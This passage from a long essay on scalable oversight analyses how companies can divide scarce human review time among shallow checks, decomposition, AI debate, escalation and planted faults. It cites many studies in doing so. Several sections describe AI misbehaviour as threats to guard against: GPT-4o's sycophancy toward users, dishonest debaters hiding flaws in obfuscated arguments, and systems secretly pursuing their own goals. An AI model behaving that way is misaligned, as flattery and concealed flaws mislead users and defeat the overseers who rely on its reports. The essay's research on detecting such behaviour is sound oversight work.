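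When the model's answer was wrong, people reached the right one in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. A majority vote would probably lower accuracy on questions like these, because most people get them wrong.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other participants when the model's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so another study should confirm the result before anyone relies on it. Readers can also miss a flaw in an argument, even when an opposing argument is beside it.

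The second study gave people more time and better evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet to check it. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%.

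People were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and checking those does not test its conclusion. Longer reviews may therefore do little good if reviewers spend the time confirming what they already believe.

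The participants also seem to have made very similar mistakes. If each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being right, scores on 48 questions would have had a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. The actual standard deviation in the group without the list was only about 4 points, which suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and wrong. If they all answered the same 48 questions, the correlation between two people's errors was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. With errors that correlated, even an unlimited panel of such reviewers would be worth no more than about two independent ones.

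Ten other people did the same research without AI, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the answers, and the worst two got 50% and 58%. The group was small and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison only suggests that the model's answers may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores.

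Reviewers who haven't seen the system's answer may be more useful on a panel, even if they are no more accurate individually, because they would not all start with the same belief. If nine people were each right 73% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority verdict would be correct 93% of the time. Real reviewers would do worse because they would find many of the same web pages.

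Asking reviewers for a first guess isn't enough, because participants in both studies gave one before they saw the model's answer. A company would need to let at least some reviewers do their research before they see the model's answer. This is easy for a factual question but harder for a long program, which a reviewer can't judge without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues also warn that reviewers may guess what a powerful system would say and defer to it even without seeing its answer.

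Some earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022 experiments by Samuel Bowman and co-authors, people who talked to a model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suggest that people did well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That works less well as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

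### Biases that appear only in the totals

Some faults don't appear in any single item. Suppose an AI system handles refund requests and approves 52% of those from one group of customers but only 50% of those from another group with equally good claims. Out of 5,000 requests from the second group, the bias causes about 100 refusals. These are probably borderline requests, which the system could reasonably have decided either way.

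A panel that voted on one of these refusals would probably find it reasonable. So might an expert who spent a day on it, because nothing in the file shows what the system would have decided for a customer from the other group. The company has to compare approval rates. With *n* decisions per group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

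This is one percentage point for 5,000 decisions per group, so a true gap of two points would typically show up as a difference of about two standard errors. The chance of detecting it with the usual 5% test of statistical significance rises steeply with the number of decisions:

| Decisions per group | Standard error | Chance of detecting a two-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | 5% |
| 500 | 3.2 points | 10% |
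| 5,000 | 1 point | 52% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 98% |

With only 50 decisions per group, the test would flag bias about 5% of the time, the same as when there is no bias. Even with 5,000, the company would miss the gap about half the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence that there is no gap. A company that compares 20 pairs of equally treated groups should also expect about one pair to look biased by chance.

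With an AI system, the company can run a more sensitive test by submitting the same request twice and changing only the customer's group. Suppose 3% of requests succeed only for the favoured group and 1% succeed only for the other group. The gap is still two points, but differences between customers' claims no longer add noise. With 5,000 such pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, which would make the gap unmistakable.

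Quick checks are still useful when a person has to judge the outcome, such as whether an answer was rude. Suppose reviewers judge rudeness correctly 70% of the time for both groups. Their mistakes shrink a true gap of two percentage points to 0.8 points, so the company needs roughly six times as many judgements to detect it. Individual verdicts don't have to be reliable, because random mistakes average out over thousands of items. But if most reviewers share the system's bias, collecting more judgements won't reveal it.

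Part of the problem with sycophancy appears only across many replies, since one encouraging reply may be harmless even if a model that encourages everyone is not. Totals can reveal this pattern only if someone has recorded the relevant behavior. OpenAI pooled its test users' reactions to the GPT-4o update, but later said those tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail. A record of how often the model agreed with users who were wrong might have shown it.

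Reviewers also can't tell from the totals alone what caused a gap between groups. One group may have sent in weaker claims, or the system may be using some detail that happens to differ between the groups. Finding the cause takes a deep review of how the system reaches its decisions, and reviewers can use the totals to decide where to look.

### Rare faults that anyone would notice

Many shallow checks still work better than a few deep reviews when a fault is rare but easy to see, such as an occasional answer in the wrong language. Reviewers don't need training or extra evidence to recognise such a fault, so they have no reason to all make the same mistake.

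Wide use also exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and monitored its use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Sycophancy wasn't rare in the updated model, but its most alarming examples may have been, and a small test could easily have missed them.

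How OpenAI read the feedback may have mattered as much as the number of users. An average rating works somewhat like a majority vote, so it can look good even if a small minority of users saw something disturbing. After the release, a single striking example could get the company's attention, much as one objection does under the any-flag rule. OpenAI has not said which signals convinced it, so this is only a plausible explanation.

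Relying on the public to find faults also means the public suffers from them first. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, but it took until Tuesday to restore the old version for everyone. It now plans to let volunteers try some new models before release, which could add many more quick checks while exposing fewer people to faults.

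## Can a hard judgement be divided into small checks that people get right?

In most of the panels so far, everyone judged the same whole item, so whatever misled one reviewer could mislead them all. *Decomposition* divides a hard judgement into smaller ones that different people can check. It is the strongest case for shallow checks, because someone who couldn't judge the whole item in three minutes may still be able to judge a small enough part of it. But combining the small verdicts into the right overall verdict is harder than it sounds.

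### One question as a tree

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students, an example from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The system searches for studies, discards the unsuitable ones and combines the rest in a statistical analysis. To check the answer as a whole, a reviewer would have to read every study, which could take days. A company could instead divide the question:

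- Did the search find the relevant studies?
- Did the system keep the right ones? For each study:
  - Was it a randomised trial?
  - Did it measure final exam results after at least six weeks?
  - Is it free of clear flaws in its methods?
- Did the system analyse the results correctly?

Someone who knows no statistics can read one paragraph and check whether a trial lasted six weeks. The analysis is still too hard for a shallow check, so the company would have to divide it further or give it to an expert.

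Dividing the work doesn't necessarily reduce it. Answering three questions about each of 30 studies takes 90 checks, or four and a half hours at three minutes per check. But people without much expertise can do most of those checks, and many people can work at once.

### How errors build up

More checks also mean more chances to make a mistake. If an argument has 100 steps, and reviewers judge each step correctly 99% of the time and independently, the chance that all 100 verdicts are right is 0.99^100, or 37%. If three people check each step and the majority decides, this rises to 97%. Less accurate reviewers need many more checks:

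| Accuracy of one check | One check per step | Three checks per step | Five checks per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 48% | 89% |
| 0.90 | under 0.01% | 6% | 42% |

At an accuracy of 0.90, it takes 11 checks per step to reach 97%, which is 1,100 checks for one argument.

Most of these mistakes are rejections of sound arguments. If an argument is sound only when every step is, the company should reject it when a reviewer finds any step flawed. With one check per step at 99% accuracy, that rule wrongly rejects 63% of sound arguments. It also rejects at least 99% of flawed arguments, because the reviewer of a flawed step will notice the flaw 99% of the time, and false alarms about other steps only make rejection more likely.

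These figures assume that checkers make errors independently. If everyone misjudges the same 1% of steps, the chance of getting all 100 right stays at 37% no matter how many people check them. Dividing a judgement that most people get wrong can produce steps that most people get right, but it doesn't help if the misleading part remains as one of the steps.

Even a check that someone carries out correctly can pass a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separately bounds how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. For example, running a program on one input can miss a bug that affects other inputs, and the person may also misread the result. Repeating the test on the same input can correct the misreading, but it can't reveal the bug.

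### When the parts don't add up

Reviewers can judge every part correctly and still reach the wrong overall answer. The questions about caffeine, for example, don't cover whether researchers left studies unpublished because they had found no effect. If many did, every study the reviewers see could pass every check and the overall answer could still be wrong.

Even with a good division, votes on the parts can contradict the vote on the whole. Suppose an AI-written reply to a bank's customer should go out only if its facts are right and it follows the bank's policy:

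| | Are the facts right? | Does it follow policy? | Should it go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a different majority rejects the reply, which is known as the *discursive dilemma*. The bank has to decide in advance whether to follow the votes on the conditions or the votes on the reply.

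Voting on each condition separately can be far more accurate than voting on the whole reply when there are many conditions and reviewers make independent errors. Suppose a sound reply has to meet five conditions, and each of 11 reviewers judges each condition correctly 80% of the time. A reviewer will think that a sound reply meets all five only 33% of the time, so a majority will approve it only 11% of the time. If the bank counts the votes on each condition separately, it will approve a sound reply 94% of the time and reject about 99% of replies that fail one condition.

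However, if Reviewers 2 and 3 in the table have each found a real fault, counting votes this way discards both findings, so the any-flag rule is safer when faults are hard to notice.

### Ought's experiments

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each smaller claim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Judges saw one step at a time, with no time limit, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

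Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than guessing. With the smaller claims and quotes, they accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the data, and two other rules gave 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. A simpler version, with quotes directly under the main claim, reached 65%, so it isn't clear that the extra layer helped.

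Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. In eight of nine false claims that passed under one of the looser rules, they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer on Ebert's site was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and no quote could show that evidence was missing.

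Some true claims failed because no short quote could support them. For example, a critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that they like a film without saying so in any one sentence, and dividing the paragraph into quotes loses that evidence.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an earlier experiment, from 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems. Each person had ten minutes with the notes and code that earlier people had left, then passed everything on. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four, although some problems received only a few turns.

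In one relay, 41 people worked on a problem in turn for ten minutes each, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. Ten minutes was too short to understand the problem and the code well enough to find it. One participant recalled making the most progress when there was a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The relay tested problem-solving rather than checking, and it had no comparison group. But it suggests that when people divide the time without dividing the task, they can waste much of that time catching up.

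### Debate about a single step

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. The systems can divide the question as they argue, until the person only has to judge one small step that the systems still dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI system writes the change, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without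 reading the rest of the change.

The simplest method in the 2024 paper is similar. One system writes out every step of its argument, the other names a step it says is wrong, and a person checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements needn't grow with the length of the argument. They call this *doubly-efficient* debate because the honest system's work also stays manageable, growing in proportion to T log T for an argument of *T* steps, only slightly faster than the argument itself. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also finds that, in theory, a judge has to inspect very little of a debate's transcript.

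A single check seems to avoid the build-up of errors, but the person's average accuracy is no longer a good guide to whether that check will be right. If people misjudge one step in every 100, they would judge a randomly chosen step correctly 99% of the time. But a dishonest system can dispute the one sound step that looks wrong, or hide its own flaw in a step that looks right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

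They do allow for questions on which people disagree. In the caffeine example, one system might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other system disputes the estimate, the company asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it. Telling 75% from 65% reliably would take about 300 people, so even one disputed step can require many shallow checks.

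The number also depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in these estimates. If a small error can shift the probability of the final answer by up to *K* times as much, the number of human judgements grows with K². An average of many people's answers has a low *K*, but *K* is high if the conclusion depends on whether an odd or even number of people said yes, because one changed answer can reverse it. The published method uses very cautious constants, and even with a *K* of 1 it would require roughly 20 million judgements on the disputed step, which is far too many even though the number is fixed.

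### How well people judge debates

Experiments with people have mostly tested a looser form of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, and about half started with a false belief about the subject. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again.

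In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single copy of the model argued for one of the two answers, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 people and the other about 80, so chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debates, 61.3% were right after reading one, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

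Combining people's answers helped a little. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 did better, with 75% accuracy, but they gave only 28% of the answers.

Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters if a developer wants a model to judge debates during training because people are too slow.

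*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast when people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. Earlier results were mixed. In 2022 experiments by Parrish and co-authors, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. But in 2023, Michael and co-authors found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

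Presentation can also sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Changing how one side argued shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. These judges had to weigh two whole cases. Someone who only looks up a library version has less to be swayed by, but none of these experiments tested debates that end in such a narrow check.

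### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate depends on whether the honest system can find the flaw. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides may know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can tell where it is. They had seen this happen when people debated physics problems.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and a dishonest system claims that it is prime. The system divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest system can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims about the ranges must be false. But finding a factor could take longer than any computer can manage, so the honest system can't identify which claim is false.

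If the dishonest system divides its argument into ten claims, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten, there are 1,000 small claims and perhaps only one is false. A person who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding the false one, reviewers would have to check 950. Rejecting every argument that a critic says has a flaw the critic can't find would also fail, because a dishonest critic can say this about a long, sound argument.

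Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the honest system to write out a full argument that people could check. For a large program, that could mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover–estimator debate*, which doesn't require the full argument. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two systems repeat the process on that claim. A person judges the final claim.

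Suppose the prover makes ten claims and one is false, but neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it finds, so hiding the flaw gains it very little, and the estimator can win without finding the flaw.

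To win, an honest prover must also know the right answers to its smaller claims, and its argument must be *stable*, so that small doubts about the parts don't create a large doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity.

For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove its majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument in which all 100 steps must hold has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, exactly one step might always be wrong, without anyone knowing which, and the argument would then be certain to fail.

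Stability also determines how strongly the method rewards honesty. With *d* levels of division, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d + 1)

With three levels, this is 1 in 256 when ρ is 4 and 1 in 100 million when ρ is 100. The proof also requires each claim to have only a few parts, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts.

If the only available arguments are unstable, the method rejects them, even the sound ones. An honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, so instability makes the method less useful but doesn't let more false claims through. All of this assumes that the person's final judgement is right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a method that, on problems with stable divisions, does at least as well as any other that uses human judgements only by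 asking questions and receiving answers.

### Specialists who rule answers out

Another way to divide a question is by expertise. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers.

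Each question has *K* possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each one. For every question, the company picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. Whenever the specialist says no, the company notes whether the AI system had chosen that option. If *q* is the share of these cases in which the system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, its estimated accuracy is

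(K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

With four options and a *q* of 0.9, the system's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The correction is needed because the specialist rules out only one of the three wrong options, so two-thirds of the system's mistakes fall on the other two and go undetected.

This method needs more labels than an ordinary answer key. If a question has *K* options and the system's accuracy is *A*, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* labels that each rule out an option to match the precision of one label that gives the right answer. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 labels with four options and 12.4 with ten.

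The formula also magnifies the effect of specialists' mistakes. With four options, errors that lower *q* by two percentage points lower the estimated accuracy by six. The formula estimates accuracy over many questions, so it can't show whether a particular answer is right. To confirm one diagnosis, a hospital would need either the specialist in that field to confirm it or all the other specialists to rule out theirs. The true diagnosis would also have to be among the options.

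Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions and used the estimates to choose better designs for AI systems. A developer could therefore improve a system on questions that no single expert can answer, as long as each specialist is reliable in their own field.

### Parts that still need judgement

Some questions don't divide into parts with clear answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how people might use AI research to decide whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One smaller question is how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree about that even after studying the experiment carefully.

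Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition still helps if people find each part easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true for this kind of research. A team could divide a decision into 50 questions and find that 49 are easy but the last is nearly as hard as the original decision. The 49 easy answers might make the decision look better supported than it is.

The verdicts on the parts may also depend on one another. Suppose ten research papers that all rely on the same assumption each conclude that a system is safe. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and invalidates them all, there is at least a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. Reviewers who each check one paper may judge it correctly and never learn that the other nine share its assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate, don't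 combine such verdicts satisfactorily.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are the extreme case of decomposition. In a *machine-checked proof*, the statement and its proof are written in a formal language, and a program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If people checked a proof of 10,000 steps with 99.9% accuracy per step, they would get every step right about once in 22,000 attempts. A proof checker applies the same rules to all 10,000 steps with the same reliability, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

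People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a company wants an AI system to write a program that sorts a list of customers, and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The proof would be correct even though the program is useless, because the statement didn't also require the output to contain the same customers as the input.

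Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem about debates with disagreeing human judges has a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its method differs slightly from the one in the 2024 paper, including in how it generates random numbers and in its constants. According to the paper, readers should trust the formal constants if in doubt. The Lean proof can confirm that the theorem follows from its definitions, but not that real people's judgements behave as those definitions assume.

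Definitions also caused trouble in the work on prover–estimator debate. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false, and three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake. A proof checker would have rejected the false theorem, but people would still have had to decide which new definition captured what they meant by a stable argument.

A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so several people can read it. But they could all miss the same flaw. For example, "the output is in alphabetical order" sounds like a complete description of sorting, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A reviewer who tries to write a bad program that satisfies the statement may think of this one within minutes.

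## How should a fixed budget of human attention be divided?

Even when a judgement is divided into parts, some parts still take an expert hours, so a company has to decide how much of its reviewers' time to keep for deep reviews. Suppose its AI system produces 1,000 outputs a week and its reviewers have 100 hours a week to check them. If a shallow check takes three minutes and a deep review takes two hours, the reviewers can do 2,000 checks, 50 reviews or some mixture.

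Twenty of the outputs have a visible fault, which a shallow check finds with probability 0.6 and a deep review with probability 0.95. Another 50 have a hidden fault, which a shallow check never finds and a deep review finds with probability 0.7. One objection stops an output, and reviewers make independent errors.

### Three ways to spend 100 hours

| Plan | Visible faults found (of 20) | Hidden faults found (of 50) | Chance of finding any hidden fault |
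|---|---|---|---|
| Two shallow checks of every output | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Deep reviews of 50 random outputs | 1 | 2 | 83% |
| One shallow check of every output, and 25 deep reviews | 12 | 1 | 59% |

Two shallow checks have a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance of finding a visible fault. Each random deep review has a 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% chance of finding a hidden fault, so 50 of them have a 1 − 0.965^50 ≈ 83% chance of finding at least one.

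If the company only counts faults, shallow checks win easily. But a deep reviewer who finds a fault may also find out what caused it, and the company can then remove every other fault with the same cause. Suppose it always manages to do this for hidden faults, and that the visible faults are unrelated to one another. The number of faults it removes then depends on how many causes the 50 hidden faults have:

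| Causes of the hidden faults | All shallow | Half and half | All deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, with one fault each | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| 5, with ten faults each | 17 | 20 | 16 |
| 1, with all 50 faults | 17 | 42 | 43 |

With a single cause, one deep review that happens to find it is worth more than all 2,000 shallow checks. With five causes, the even split does best, because the company catches most of the visible faults and still has a fair chance of finding some of the causes. A company rarely knows in advance how many causes there are, so it has good reason to split the time. The even split is never the worst of the three plans here, and when it isn't the best, it falls short by only one to four faults.

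Visible faults can also share a cause. If all 20 did, 200 shallow checks, which take only ten hours, would have a 91% chance of finding at least one of them.

### What false alarms cost

These plans leave out the time spent handling objections. Suppose each shallow check wrongly objects to 5% of the outputs that have no visible fault. Checking every output once then produces about 61 objections, of which 12 are correct. Checking every output twice produces about 112, of which 17 are correct.

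If each objection takes ten minutes to settle, all 112 take 19 hours, so the all-shallow plan no longer fits in the week. A more realistic mixture is 50 hours to check every output once, ten hours to settle the objections and 40 hours for deep reviews of 20 randomly chosen outputs. The chance of finding a hidden fault is then 51%, down from 59%.

With this extra time included, the first check of every output takes about five hours per fault found. The second takes about 12 hours per fault because it finds only five more faults. Random deep reviews take about 57 hours per hidden fault. So the company should replace the second round of checks with deep reviews if finding a hidden fault is worth nearly five times as much as finding a visible one. It should start cutting the first round only if a hidden fault is worth more than 11 times as much.

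The time it takes to settle an objection can matter more than the time it takes to make one. If every objection needed a two-hour deep review, each output would take over ten minutes on average instead of three, and the company could check only about 580 of its 1,000 outputs.

### Escalating the doubtful cases

*Escalation* means sending an item from a shallow check to a deep review. A common rule is to escalate whenever two reviewers disagree. In the example, checking every output twice would produce about 103 disagreements, and reviewing them all in depth would take 205 hours. In about 93 of them, one reviewer would have objected to an output with no visible fault. Escalation therefore needs either fewer false alarms or a first stage that takes less reviewer time.

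An AI model can handle the cheaper first stage by rating every item, and people then look at the items where it is least confident. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to split data labelling between people and language models, and cites a 2021 study in which the method cut costs by 50 to 96%.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. People recruited online did their own research and judged the same sentences, spending a little over two minutes on each.

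| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people rating the 280 least confident sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. People were worse than the AI overall, but they improved the result when they rated only these sentences, which took about 15% of the time needed to rate everything.

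Seeing search results and quotations from the AI helped people, but they relied on it too much when they also saw its verdict and its confidence. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful, so a company would have to repeat the comparison from time to time.

Escalation misses mistakes that every rater makes confidently. The percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and that roughly 125 of them, more than half, were on the 1,638 sentences that no person checked under this scheme. Panels have the same problem. Kohli's nine AI judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed.

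*ACT as Human* (2025) describes a similar gap in a process where one AI model labels data, another AI step criticises the labels, and people correct them. When people reviewed only as many items as the model had probably mislabelled, some errors remained because the critic had missed them. Adding a 10% buffer of human review nearly eliminated the resulting loss of performance in four of six datasets and reduced it in the other two.

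### Random deep reviews of approved outputs

A buffer of the next most suspicious items doesn't help with faults that arouse no suspicion. Of the 1,000 outputs, 5% have a hidden fault. Hidden faults don't affect what shallow reviewers see, so the share is still 5% among outputs that two of them both approve. The only way to find these faults is to review a random sample of approved outputs deeply.

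If the system keeps making the same kind of mistake, 20 random reviews a week have a 51% chance of finding a hidden fault in the first week and a 94% chance within four weeks. Even if 20 deep reviews find nothing, and each would have found a hidden fault 70% of the time, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 20% of outputs have a hidden fault. After 200 clean reviews, that limit falls to about 2%.

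These figures hold only if the outputs to be reviewed are chosen at random. A reviewer who picks outputs that look odd may find more faults, but can't use the result to estimate how many faults are in outputs that look normal. The company could choose some outputs at random and others because they look odd, and keep separate records for each group.

### Planted faults as a measurement

All of these calculations depend on numbers that a company doesn't know at first, such as the 0.6 chance that a shallow check finds a visible fault. The company can estimate them by planting known faults among the ordinary outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Planted faults can also keep reviewers alert.

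Suppose the company plants 100 faults and has two people check each one separately. Each person finds 60. How useful the second person is depends on the overlap:

| Result for the 100 planted faults | If errors are independent | If errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both find it | 36 | 50 |
| Only one finds it | 48 | 20 |
| Both miss it | 16 | 30 |

In the right-hand column, the two reviewers together find 70 faults instead of 84. Their errors have a correlation of (0.50 − 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.58, so they are equivalent to 1.26 independent reviewers by the formula for the effective number. In the company's weekly work, two checks per output would then find 14 visible faults instead of 17, so the second round of checks would be an even worse use of 50 hours.

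The test takes ten hours, though the company can spread it over several weeks. A much smaller test would measure competence roughly but could easily miss the correlation. With only 20 planted faults, the expected number that both people miss would be three in one column and six in the other, and chance could explain that difference.

Real faults can't replace planted ones for this purpose. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The same arithmetic can be applied to faults. If two independent reviewers each find 12 real faults and seven of those are the same, there are probably about 12 × 12 / 7 ≈ 21 in total. But reviewers who tend to notice the same things would have about ten faults in common, and the estimate would fall to 14. The 50 hidden faults wouldn't affect the estimate, because neither reviewer ever finds one.

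A company can plant hidden faults to test whether its shallow checks catch them. If reviewers find none of 30, their chance of catching any given one is probably below 10%. The company should also include items known to be sound, to measure false alarms. Planted faults only test for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant, so the company still needs deep reviews of randomly chosen items, which can also reveal faults to plant in the next round.

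*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) estimates each labeller's accuracy and uses those estimates to decide which items need more labels. It stops collecting labels for an item once the answer is certain enough. In simulations, this method labelled about 23 to 50% more items on the same budget.

### Comparing two systems

A company sometimes wants to know which of two AI systems is better, without needing a reliable verdict on any particular output. For systems that give yes-or-no answers, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget of human labels, it is best to label as many items as possible once each instead of labelling fewer items several times and taking the majority.

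Suppose a budget for comparing two systems covers either three labels per item or one label each on three times as many items. If each label is right with probability *q*, the expected difference between the systems' scores is the true difference multiplied by 2q − 1. At *q* = 0.7, a majority of three labels is right 78.4% of the time, which raises that factor from 0.4 to 0.57, or by 42%. Labelling three times as many items instead divides the random noise by √3, which helps as much as a 73% increase in the expected difference. A majority of three can never increase the expected difference by more than 50%, so labelling more items is always better on this rough measure. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies by computer and found no exception.

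The result holds only if labels are right more than half the time and their errors don't favour the worse system. If the worse system has learned to imitate the labellers' mistakes, using one label per item can make it look better, and taking the majority of several labels may correct that. The result also assumes that new items cost almost nothing. Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels per item on a small initial sample, to see where people disagree and to improve the instructions.

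*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with real ratings. Studies that rated each document once gave more stable rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the better use of a fixed budget. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits raises the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

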